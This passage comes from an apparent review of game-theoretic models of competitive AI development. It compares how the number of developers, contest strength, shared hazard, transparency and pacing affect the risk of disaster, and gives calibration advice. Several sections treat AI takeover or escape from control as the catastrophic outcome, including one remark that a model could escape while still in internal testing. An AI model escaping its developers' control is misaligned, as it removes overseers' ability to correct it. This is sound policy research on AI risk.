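- If it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, it now has an extra chance ε of causing a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With μ at 1 it comes to:

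| Developers | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 80% | 90% |

More developers make the race more dangerous because each one gains as much as before from cutting corners but gives less weight to the danger. Each developer worries about its own carelessness only in the cases where it wins, which is one in ten when there are ten developers. Halving the number of developers has the same effect on the risk as halving the enmity or doubling μ.

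The payoffs used earlier, 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for a disaster, give an enmity of 0.2, because the gap between winning and losing is a fifth of the gap between winning and disaster. With μ at 1, developers with these payoffs would take every precaution if there were no more than five of them. A modeller who tested only two developers would conclude the race was safe and miss the 50% risk with ten.

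The result can reverse if each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 56% for two developers and 72% for five, but with μ at 5, it is 3% for two and 1.3% for five. Only weak developers take risks in this version, and a weak developer is less likely to win when there are more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging groups to merge, and think that dividing them would help only in very specific situations. They also found that knowing more about capabilities generally raises the risk.

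### Speed and safety from the same budget

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety instead of simply choosing a safety level. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed total of resources, together they put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

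Their model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which achieving AGI changes from an expected gain to an expected loss for the firm that achieves it. Firms keep racing even above this size. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and that everyone loses 20 in a disaster. If AGI carries a 20% risk of disaster, the winner expects 8 − 4, or 4. If competition pushes the risk up to 40%, the winner expects 6 − 8, or −2. But a firm that lets an equally careless rival win expects −8, so it still prefers to win. In this example, the critical market size is the number of firms that brings the risk to one third, where the winner's expected gain is zero.

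Dziuda gave the same reason in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026), saying that other firms are racing and that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of investment over time. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss. Bueno de Mesquita suggested in the Harris School article that some firms might support common rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

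Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it increases the risk of disaster only when the number of firms is above the critical market size. With fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small market. Dziuda favoured both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

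Adding a firm to a model can mean splitting existing resources or adding new ones. A start-up founded by engineers who leave a large laboratory may divide the existing pool of talent and money, while a government that enters the race brings a new budget. A model needs separate parameters for the number of firms and the resources of each to distinguish these effects. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) takes up the separate question of how much rivalry speeds up development.

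### When the least careful developer sets the risk

A year before that paper, one of its three authors had found the opposite. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more reduces recklessness. He starts with the example of the atomic bomb. In 1942, leading physicists in both the American and the German projects worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, which would have had the same consequences whichever side's bomb caused it.

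In Polborn's model, each developer chooses how far to loosen the restraints on its technology, a level he calls x. If any developer's x reaches a critical level, which nobody knows, everyone dies. The risk therefore depends only on the developer with the highest x, as under the weakest-effort rule. If there is no disaster, the developers compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its own x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all developers. When α is large, a small technical edge usually decides the contest. A disaster is worth −1, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and the prize is worth π.

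A developer that is more careful than the loosest one gives up some of its chance of winning without making anybody safer. In any equilibrium without randomising, all developers therefore choose the same level, even if some want the prize much less than others. The most eager developer decides how low that level can be. If the risk rises in proportion to x, and N is the number of developers, Polborn's formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium is

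risk = 1 / [1 + (N²/(N−1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

When α is 3 and π is 0.1, meaning the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a disaster, the risk is 6.7% with two developers and 4.5% with five. A developer with no competitor would take no risk.

The formula rules out only small departures from the common level, and with more developers a large departure can pay. If five developers accept a 4.5% risk, one of them could loosen its restraints by half. The risk would rise to 6.7%, but this developer's chance of winning the contest would jump from 20% to 46%, and it would come out slightly ahead. Checking larger departures as well gives somewhat higher risks:

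| Developers | α = 3, formula | α = 3, all departures checked | α = 30, formula | α = 30, all departures checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Two developers are still the worst case in these examples, but extra developers help much less than the formula suggests when a small edge decides the winner. The right-hand columns also show how reckless the developers can be even though each fears a disaster ten times as much as it values the prize.

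The result is fragile in two other ways. It describes the safest equilibrium, but it is always an equilibrium for every developer to be completely reckless, too. Polborn notes that the developers would reach the safest equilibrium if they moved one after another. Developers in a race don't move in a set order, though, and without one, agreeing on restraint probably gets harder as their number grows.

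He also holds the most eager developer's valuation of the prize fixed as others join. Suppose three newcomers join two developers who value the prize at 0.1, with α at 3. If one newcomer values it at more than about 0.15, the five are more dangerous than the original two. If that newcomer values it at 0.3, the risk is about 12%. More competitors are therefore safer only if the newcomers are not much more eager to win than the developers already racing.

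### Why extra developers have opposite effects

In both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Polborn's, a developer weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher risk of disaster. The models differ in how this gain and this added risk change with the number of developers.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when developers don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, the gain from reducing safety doesn't depend on the number of developers. Each developer takes account of the extra danger only if it wins, so the danger counts for half with two developers and for a fifth with five. In Polborn's model, the danger counts in full because the least careful developer endangers everyone whether or not it wins. The gain from reducing safety also shrinks as developers are added, because a small edge is less likely to beat all the others. With N developers, this gain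 is proportional to (N−1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five.

Other combinations of the assumptions show which of them matters. A developer's temptation is the gain from cutting a corner divided by the danger the developer takes into account. For each combination, the table gives the factor by which temptation changes when the number of developers rises from two to five.

| | A small edge gains as much in a crowd | A small edge gains less in a crowd |
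|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's carelessness counts | × 2.5 (Armstrong and colleagues) | × 1.6 |
| The least careful developer sets the risk | × 1 | × 0.64 (Polborn) |

Extra developers reduce the temptation only if both of Polborn's assumptions hold. The bottom row of the table omits a smaller, opposing effect. With more developers, each expects a smaller share of the prize, so it has slightly less to lose in a disaster and is a little more reckless. Polborn has to assume that the prize is worth no more than avoiding the disaster, because otherwise this effect could outweigh the main one.

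For AI, the choice of row depends on what happens after one developer wins. If the first superintelligence would prevent any other from being built, only its maker's precautions matter. If several companies run systems of similar power, any of them could cause the disaster. According to Amodei, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the bottom row seems to fit better until one of them pulls far ahead. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes a third assumption, that the most advanced technology sets the hazard and a rival close behind adds nothing to it.

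The choice of column depends on how many developers are close rivals. A tenth company that is three years behind hardly changes how much the leader gains from a small edge, so a modeller should count only developers with a real chance of winning. But the tenth company can still cause a disaster if its technology is powerful enough. The model may therefore need separate parameters for the number of competitors for the prize and the number of possible sources of disaster.

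### When a rival's release is a safety test

All these models treat the disaster as final. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) instead studies dangers that a firm can stop by withdrawing its product, and finds that competition can make firms release too late as well as too early. Two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or to test it internally and perhaps release it later. A release shows for certain whether the system is safe, while a test detects only some unsafe systems. The two systems are often built in similar ways, so if one is unsafe, the other is likely to be unsafe too. A firm that waits can therefore learn from its rival's release without releasing its own system, but if the rival's system proves safe, the rival will keep the larger share of the market.

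Take a case in which the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 30%. The market is worth 1 in each of two periods if the systems are safe. An unsafe release costs 4 in liability, which the firms split if both release. A firm that releases first keeps 60% of the market when the other follows, and internal tests detect 70% of unsafe systems. Choi and colleagues' assumptions then give these payoffs:

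| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| release | release | 0.10 |
| release | wait | −0.08 |
| wait | release | 0.28 |
| wait | wait | 0.04 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and get 0.04, although each would get 0.10 if both released. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which releasing is the cooperative choice. The public good is information, and a firm that waits free-rides on it.

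Now suppose that tests detect every unsafe system and that the first firm to release keeps 90% of the market. If both firms wait, each gets 0.35. If one releases, the other gets 0.07 by waiting and 0.10 by releasing too. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which both may release only because each fears that the other will. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

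Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms tend to release too early when the risk is low and too late when it is higher. When the risk is higher still, no firm releases early. "Too late" means later than would maximise the firms' joint profit. Society may well prefer the delay, since the firms are liable for only part of the harm. When the harm to society is large, they find that it is usually best for neither firm to release early.

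Their model has only two firms, so it cannot show how additional firms would behave. It does show that a rival can give a firm a reason to wait. That cannot happen in a model where any disaster kills everyone, because no firm would be left to learn from it. A modeller should ask whether the industry would survive the first accident. Faulty driverless cars can be taken off the road, and their makers can learn from each other's crashes. If a system escapes human control, there may be no second period in which developers can use what they learned.

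### Testing the number before relying on it

Most modellers begin with two developers because the tables are small, but this choice can affect their conclusions. Competition is least dangerous with two developers in the basic version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, but most dangerous with two in Polborn's. Mergers therefore look beneficial in the first model but harmful in the second, unless they leave a single developer. Before drawing any conclusion about mergers or new entrants, a modeller should run the same model with two, five and ten developers, first with the risk set by the winner's precautions and then with it set by the least careful developer's. If the answer changes, the modeller should look for evidence about the technology, above all whether a losing developer could still cause the disaster.

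The developers added in these runs should also differ from each other. Runs with identical developers leave out the danger that one newcomer is more eager or careless than the rest. Under the weakest-effort rule, that newcomer sets the risk for everyone. In a role-playing exercise, giving one of five teams a private reason to want the prize badly would test an agreement better than adding five more teams with the same instructions.

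## Measuring how much of the speed comes from rivalry

Developers race both because each wants the prize and because each bears only part of the harm that its speed makes more likely. How a government should slow the race depends on which reason matters more. Sharing the gains might be enough if it is the prize, but developers would have to bear more of the harm themselves if it is the second reason. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan separates the two by building a model with both, removing them one at a time and comparing the results.

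### What the model contains

Three developers each divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. They start when AI can fully automate coding and finish when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan calls this the takeoff period. At full speed, a developer puts 50% into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and finishes in 18 months.

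Computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, and better AI makes research ten times as fast by the end. From the same assumptions, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, derives how long a developer takes if it always puts a share x of its computing power into capability research. With these numbers the answer is

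months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / √(x/0.5))

Halving the research share to 25% increases the time from 18 months to only 22, because the slower developer has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) divides the hazard into two parts. One accrues each month a system is in use, because the system has more chances to act against its developer's intentions. The other accrues with every gain in capability, because training a stronger system is dangerous however slowly the developer does it. Safety research lowers both, and at a 5% safety share, each month of it cuts all later hazard by about 8%. Developers in this model cannot change their safety share, so their safety knowledge depends only on how much time has passed. A developer that slows down therefore learns more before each step but spends more months exposed to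 the monthly hazard.

The probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%. If all three developers took a month longer, the extra knowledge would lower H by 0.108 and the extra exposure would raise it by 0.026. Gan calls the net reduction, about 0.083 or 8.3%, the value of a month. It would lower the probability of disaster from 75% to about 73%.

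In the last part of the model, the developers compete for a prize. Each month of head start raises a developer's odds against a rival by about 8%, so a developer that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level. A developer that survives has a business worth 1, and the winner gets another 3. A disaster caused by any developer leaves all of them with nothing.

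### Two forces that discourage waiting

Suppose one developer takes a month longer than its rivals. Its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5%. Receiving the payoff a month later lowers it by another 0.25%. The delay also makes a disaster less likely, but only a third of the industry's hazard comes from this developer's work, so it gains only a third of what it would if every developer took the extra month. It will wait only if that industry-wide month is worth at least 8.25% of its expected payoff, three times the 2.75% it loses.

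If a common rule slowed all three developers together, none would lose ground to the others, and the hazard from all three would fall. Waiting another month would then be worthwhile as long as its value was above 0.25%.

The contest makes the gain needed to justify waiting 11 times as large, and each developer's counting only a third of the hazard triples it again, for a combined factor of 33. Gan removes the contest by turning the prize into a lottery that ignores who arrives first, and removes the hazard externality by making each developer count in full the hazard its own research adds.

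| Forces at work | Gain needed to wait a month | Research share | Months | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the race) | 8.25% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Developers move slowly under either force alone and approach full racing speed only under both. The number of developers also matters, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found too. Two developers would take about 28 months, and four would take less than 15.

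There is some reason to doubt the 69-month figure. A developer that puts 0.06% of its computing power into research can finish in under six years only because that computing power grows about 2,900-fold over that time. Anthropic's spending on computing power did double about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, but Gan calls that a fast case, and few would expect it to continue for six years. A less extreme rule, which may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, achieves much less. The best common research share under that limit is 7.7%, and the probability of disaster is still 47%.

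### Why the order of removal matters

The probability of disaster is 75% in the race and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest after that lowers it to 6%, which closes only 39% of the gap.

Both figures are correct. They differ because the two forces multiply each other, so removing either one also weakens the other, and their joint effect is attributed to whichever is removed first. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to average each force's contribution over every possible order of removal. The shares then add up to the total and don't depend on which force is removed first. In Gan's model,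 the average is 65% for the contest and 35% for the hazard externality.

The average is a fair way to divide the credit, but it does not predict the effect of any policy. The 91% figure applies to a government that could remove the rivalry between developers and change nothing else. If the government had already held developers accountable for the hazard they create, the relevant figure would be 39%.

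### One developer's restraint, and publishing everything

Gan also holds one developer at a slow pace and lets its two rivals respond.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of disaster | Probability if all three were held to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, a limit adopted by one developer achieves less than a third of what it would achieve if applied to every developer. Most of the benefit comes from the reduction in the hazard that developer creates itself. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the near-total restraint in the top row would still have lowered the probability to 61%, so their response accounts for only about 4 points of the 18-point drop. The rivals slow down a little because, with one fewer competitor, a month's lead is worth slightly less to each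 of them.

The payoff formula gives each developer an expected payoff of 0.48 in the race. If one developer drops to 0.06%, its own payoff falls to 0.38 and each rival's rises to 1.01. Under the common rule, all three get 1.59. But a pledge to follow the rule would not hold without enforcement, because a developer that secretly went back to 50% would get 2.24, while raising the probability of disaster from 6% to about 40%.

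These results depend on developers choosing one research share and keeping it for the whole period. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and stop at any time. A firm that stops when the danger is high enough knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so its restraint can end the race.

Complete publication works better in Gan's model. If every developer published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because a developer's research would move the shared arrival date and the shared hazard in the same proportion, and the developer would weigh one against the other as the whole industry would. Research would fall to 0.06%, the same level as under the common rule. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures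 Project, relies on similar reasoning. It proposes that companies publish the work done on computing power reserved for safety. A company that used that computing power for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

Real publication would fall short of this. With a three-month delay, a developer could use its discovery alone for that time, and a three-month lead raises its odds against a rival by about 25%. Developers could also withhold their best work. Published findings would reach foreign competitors too, which Gan leaves out of the model.

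### Where the inputs come from

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, which put the takeoff period at 1.5 years and the chance of an AI takeover at 75%, or about 40% if regulators limited the risk companies could take. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan likewise writes that the results calculated from them are not estimates.

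The productivity of safety research is especially uncertain because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured it in units of hazard. The model's value comes from treating the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, which is not what the AI Futures Project described. If safety research were a quarter less productive, developers would race as fast as the model allows, with 95% of computing power in research and an 89% probability of disaster. If it were a quarter more productive, the probability would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once developers responded by speeding up. This response is partly why Gan expects little from the safety audits in the White House Accord of September 2026. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, faster safety progress makes it easier to sustain pacing, which means advancing only as fast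 as safety does.

### The contest as a residual

A more serious problem is how Gan sets the strength of the contest. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds, so Gan chooses the value that makes three developers put 50% of their computing power into research. This choice attributes to rivalry all the speed that impatience and the hazard externality cannot explain, even if real developers hurry for some other reason, such as underrating the danger.

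The speed also depends heavily on the fitted value for how sensitive the contest is to a lead. If the sensitivity were half as large, research would drop from 50% to 8% and the probability of disaster to 49%. If it were twice as large, research would reach the 95% limit.

Gan varies the assumed danger to show how much the share of speed attributed to rivalry depends on this fit. For each probability in the table, Gan refits the model so that developers still race at 50%.

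| Probability of disaster at full speed | Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first |
|---|---|
| 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 25% | 69% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 15% | 35% |
| 11.8% | 0% |

At 25%, the common rule lowers the probability to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, or 44% on average, so the hazard externality now accounts for more of the gap than the contest does. When the danger is lower, developers need less of a push to race at 50%, so the fit attributes less to the contest. Gan's formula then implies that a year's lead improves a developer's odds by only about 12%, whereas in the 75% case it multiplies them by 2.5. Evidence on how much a lead helps, perhaps from how often customers switch to a newer model, could show which case is more realistic.

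If developers put the risk of full-speed development below 11.8%, they would devote more than half of their computing power to research even if speed won them nothing. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. Those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's input, but a developer acts on the risk it believes in. If all three sincerely put the risk of full-speed development at 10%, removing the contest would not bring research below 50% of their computing power, because each would still count only a third of the hazard it adds. A common rule would still slow them, because a month's delay at that pace is worth 0.63%, more than the 0.25% needed to justify a joint delay. A developer choosing alone would need more than 0.63% to delay, even without the contest.

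### Shorter takeoffs and losses outside the industry

The fit fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals put 50% into research would do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as possible, so no strength of contest makes 50% an equilibrium. Gan therefore also runs the model with the contest held at its original strength.

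| Takeoff at 50% research | Research share in the race | Length of the race | Probability of disaster, race | Probability of disaster, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 10% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9 months | 79% | 8% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 6% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 4% |

If the contest is removed first, that step closes 91% or 92% of the gap in every row. The result therefore depends much less on the length of the takeoff than on the level of danger.

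Gan's common rule maximises the combined payoff of the three developers. It ignores what everyone else would lose in a disaster and what customers would lose by waiting for better AI. Counting the disaster losses alone would call for an even slower pace, so the 6% is not a level of risk that society should accept. But counting them would hardly change the contest's share of the gap if the contest is removed first. Even if society accepted no risk at all, the gap would grow only from 69 to 75 points, and removing the contest would still close 84% of it.

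Changing a model's inputs cannot reveal an error in its structure. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loss from a disaster appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a worse disaster deters nobody, whereas in Gan's model the amount of danger changes nearly all the results.

### How to calibrate such a model and report the results

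1. List every input and mark it as measured, taken from expert judgement, assumed or fitted. In Gan's model the split of computing power is an assumption, and the strength of the contest is fitted.

2. Compare each fitted value with evidence that played no part in the fitting. A model that needs a year's lead to be almost worthless, or almost decisive, probably leaves out some other reason for racing.

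3. Check that the fitted race is an equilibrium by testing large changes in speed as well as small ones. A test of small changes alone can mistake a developer's worst choice for its best, as would happen with the nine-month takeoff.

4. Run the model with every combination of forces switched on and off. Two forces need four runs and three need eight. Publish the speed and the risk from each run before turning them into shares, then give the share for each order of removal along with the average.

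5. When changing an input, run the model once with the other values refitted and once with them held fixed. Refitting shows whether the explanation for the assumed speed survives, and holding them fixed shows how the speed itself would change.

6. Vary the uncertain inputs together. Gan mostly changes one at a time, but Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, argue that varying everything uncertain at once often reveals a much wider range of results. A modeller could draw a thousand random combinations and report the range, along with how many had no equilibrium.

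7. Change at least one structural assumption, for example by letting developers react to each other during the race or by giving them different beliefs about the danger.

8. Round the answer to what the inputs can support. Saltelli and colleagues criticise a forecast of 510,000 British deaths from COVID-19 for suggesting a precision it did not have, since varying a single input gave anything from 410,000 to 550,000. Gan's sensitivity table puts the contest's share at 91.39%. The inputs support a rougher statement: the contest accounts for most of the excess risk if developers believe the danger is very high, about half if they put it near 25%, and perhaps none if they put it near 10%.

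## Adding time and what rivals can see

In most of the models so far, including Gan's, each developer makes a single decision. Real developers watch each other for years. One that slows down can speed up again if its rivals don't slow down too, one that falls behind can catch up, and any developer can hide its best work until release. A single-decision model leaves out a developer's hope that its rivals will match its restraint and its fear that they are racing in secret. To include these, a modeller has to decide how long the race lasts, how soon rivals see each other's progress and how far apart they start.

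### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that each choose a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing at full speed) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one, and neither firm can influence it.

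There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the hazard stays the same or grows as that firm's capability moves further ahead of safety. The other firm's capability adds nothing to the hazard. A pause above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

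Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The discount rate r measures their impatience.

In this example with invented numbers, α is 0.5, β is 0.4, r is 0.15 and g is 0.5, with time in years. A firm at full speed raises its own profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at 40%. Each firm's profit therefore grows at 10% a year if both race and at 5% if both move at the speed of safety. To keep the arithmetic simple, the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold.

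### Racing, pacing and the three regions

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed.

Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance with it. If they are already above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless the wait would be too long to be worthwhile. A firm that is behind races to catch up with its rival, which adds no danger. If it moved slowly, the leader would have less reason to wait for it. The leader may race a little further, but then it pauses or moves with the threshold until its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader never waits.

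The hazard determines which strategies are equilibria. The table shows the value of each course of action to two firms that both start at the threshold, in multiples of their current yearly profit.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | racing only |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | racing and pacing |
| 30% | 10 | 2.9 | pacing only |

The lower boundary is (1−g)(α−β), or 5% in this example. This is how much faster both firms' profits grow when both race than when both pace, so below it even the firms would rather both race. No threat can hold a firm to a slower pace there, because its rival can't go faster than full speed, and a firm that races therefore always gets at least what it would get if both raced.

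Between the boundaries, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Suppose the hazard is 15% and the leader is on the threshold, half a year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If the leader races, its future is worth 5.0. If it slows to the speed of safety, its rival catches up after a year. The leader's future is then worth 8.3 if both firms pace, but only 4.6 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 12% chance that the rival will pace after catching up. But if each firm is certain that the other will always race, neither slows down, although both would gain if both paced.

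The upper boundary is (1−g)α, or 25%, which is the rate of growth in its own profit that a leader gives up by slowing from full speed to the speed of safety. When the hazard is higher, the leader gains by slowing down even if the rival never slows down in return. At a hazard of 30%, slowing down for one year and then returning to racing is worth 2.98 to the leader, compared with 2.86 for racing throughout. A leader would therefore depart from the racing strategy, so it is no longer an equilibrium.

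Firms can also make their choices depend on the whole history of the race, for example by threatening to race forever after any departure from pacing. Below the upper boundary, this threat sustains permanent pacing only if the firms prefer pacing to racing, the same condition as before. In part of the middle region, the firms can earn more by taking long turns at risky development than by pacing. The firms' payoffs include only their own lost profits, so an arrangement that suits both firms can still be bad for everyone else.

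This is more hopeful than *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where a higher risk widens the conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss. The winner in that model takes nearly everything and can't return the prize. Competition in Fudenberg and Koh's model has no end point, so a firm that slows down this year can still compete next year. Which model suits a technology depends on whether a lead can become permanent.

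### Why faster safety and patience favour pacing

Pacing costs a firm less when safety moves faster. If safety advances at 90% of the firms' top speed, a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up only a tenth of its progress. Both boundaries therefore fall as g rises:

| Speed of safety (share of top speed) | Racing only below | Pacing only above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 40% |
| 50% | 5% | 25% |
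| 90% | 1% | 5% |

With a hazard of 7% a year, racing is the only possible outcome in the top row and pacing is the only possible outcome in the bottom row. Both are possible in the middle row.

Faster safety also makes racing less dangerous and so more tempting, as in Gan's model. Fudenberg and Koh show that it raises the payoff from pacing by at least as much, provided that the hazard doesn't rise ever more steeply with distance from the threshold. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms, because they then pull away from the threshold very slowly.

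Patience matters when most of the danger comes late. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of racing. Fudenberg and Koh convert such a path into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing forever worth the same. At a discount rate of 15%, the effective hazard is 6.4%, so pacing is possible. At 30%, the firms care less about later years, so the effective hazard drops to 3.7% and only racing is possible. If the hazard is constant, patience has no effect on the boundaries.

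### How hidden progress undermines pacing

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new system stays internal for a time L before its release. Until then the rival can't see it, and it brings neither profit nor danger. A firm can now race in secret for L while its rival paces. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the firm that raced first has a lead of (1−g)L, which the rival can never close because neither firm can exceed full speed.

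Pacing survives only if this lead is too small to be worth the dangerous race that follows. Their formula gives the longest lag at which it does:

| Hazard per year | Discount rate 15% | Discount rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10% | 2.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 15% | 5 years | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

Pacing fails below the 5% boundary however short the lag, and it holds above the 25% boundary however long the lag. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. A modeller who tests a single hazard could easily conclude that a six-month lag rules out pacing, or that it makes no difference. Patience matters here even though the hazard is constant, because a patient firm gives more weight to the race that its cheating would start.

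Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest that firms could do this through an outside evaluator working within the company, such as the research group METR. They assume that internal systems are harmless, which is doubtful for AI because a model can escape control while its developer is still testing it. A simulation should use separate delays before a new system becomes visible, profitable and dangerous.

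### When copying a rival's caution works

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model calculate their best strategy. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread by imitation through a population of 100 players. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safely and then copy their rival's previous move.

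To win, a developer has to complete W steps. A safe developer completes one step per round, while an unsafe one completes s steps, with s above 1. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first to finish gets a prize B. A developer that is always unsafe loses its gains in a disaster with probability p. (A safe rival loses nothing in that disaster, so this hazard is not shared, and anyone using the model to study a common danger should change that.)

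Han and colleagues call a race "near" when the prize per step, B/W, is much larger than the benefit from each round. The prize then decides everything. With s at 1.5 and p at 75%, the average payoffs per round, as multiples of B/W, are:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | safe | s(1−p) | 0.375 |
| safe | safe | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| unsafe | unsafe | s(1−p)/2 | 0.19 |
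| safe | unsafe | 0 | 0 |

This is a stag hunt in which safe play is the better choice only if more than 60% of the other players are safe. A population split evenly between safe and unsafe players therefore drifts towards unsafe play. In the simulation, 81% of players ended up always unsafe, although everyone would have earned more if all had been safe. Safety spreads once p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, and unsafe players disappeared when p was 90%.

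Copying doesn't help in a near race. A copier that meets an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round. It then matches the rival's speed but stays half a step behind and loses the whole prize, as it would have if it had been safe throughout.

In a distant race, the prize is spread over so many steps that the benefit from each round matters more. A copier therefore loses almost nothing by playing safe for one round. Two copiers who meet stay safe for the whole race, while an unsafe player can exploit a copier only once. With a million steps and the same p, always-unsafe players made up no more than a fifth of the population. Copying did best when outsiders rarely caught unsafe development, but unconditional safety did slightly better when they often caught it.

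What Han and colleagues call distance is in effect the size of the prize relative to what developers earn during the race. Their near races had 100 steps, which gave developers plenty of time to respond to a rival, but responding was useless because a half-step lead decided the race. If luck also played a part, a developer that copied its rival and fell half a step behind would still have a nearly even chance of winning, and copying might work in near races too.

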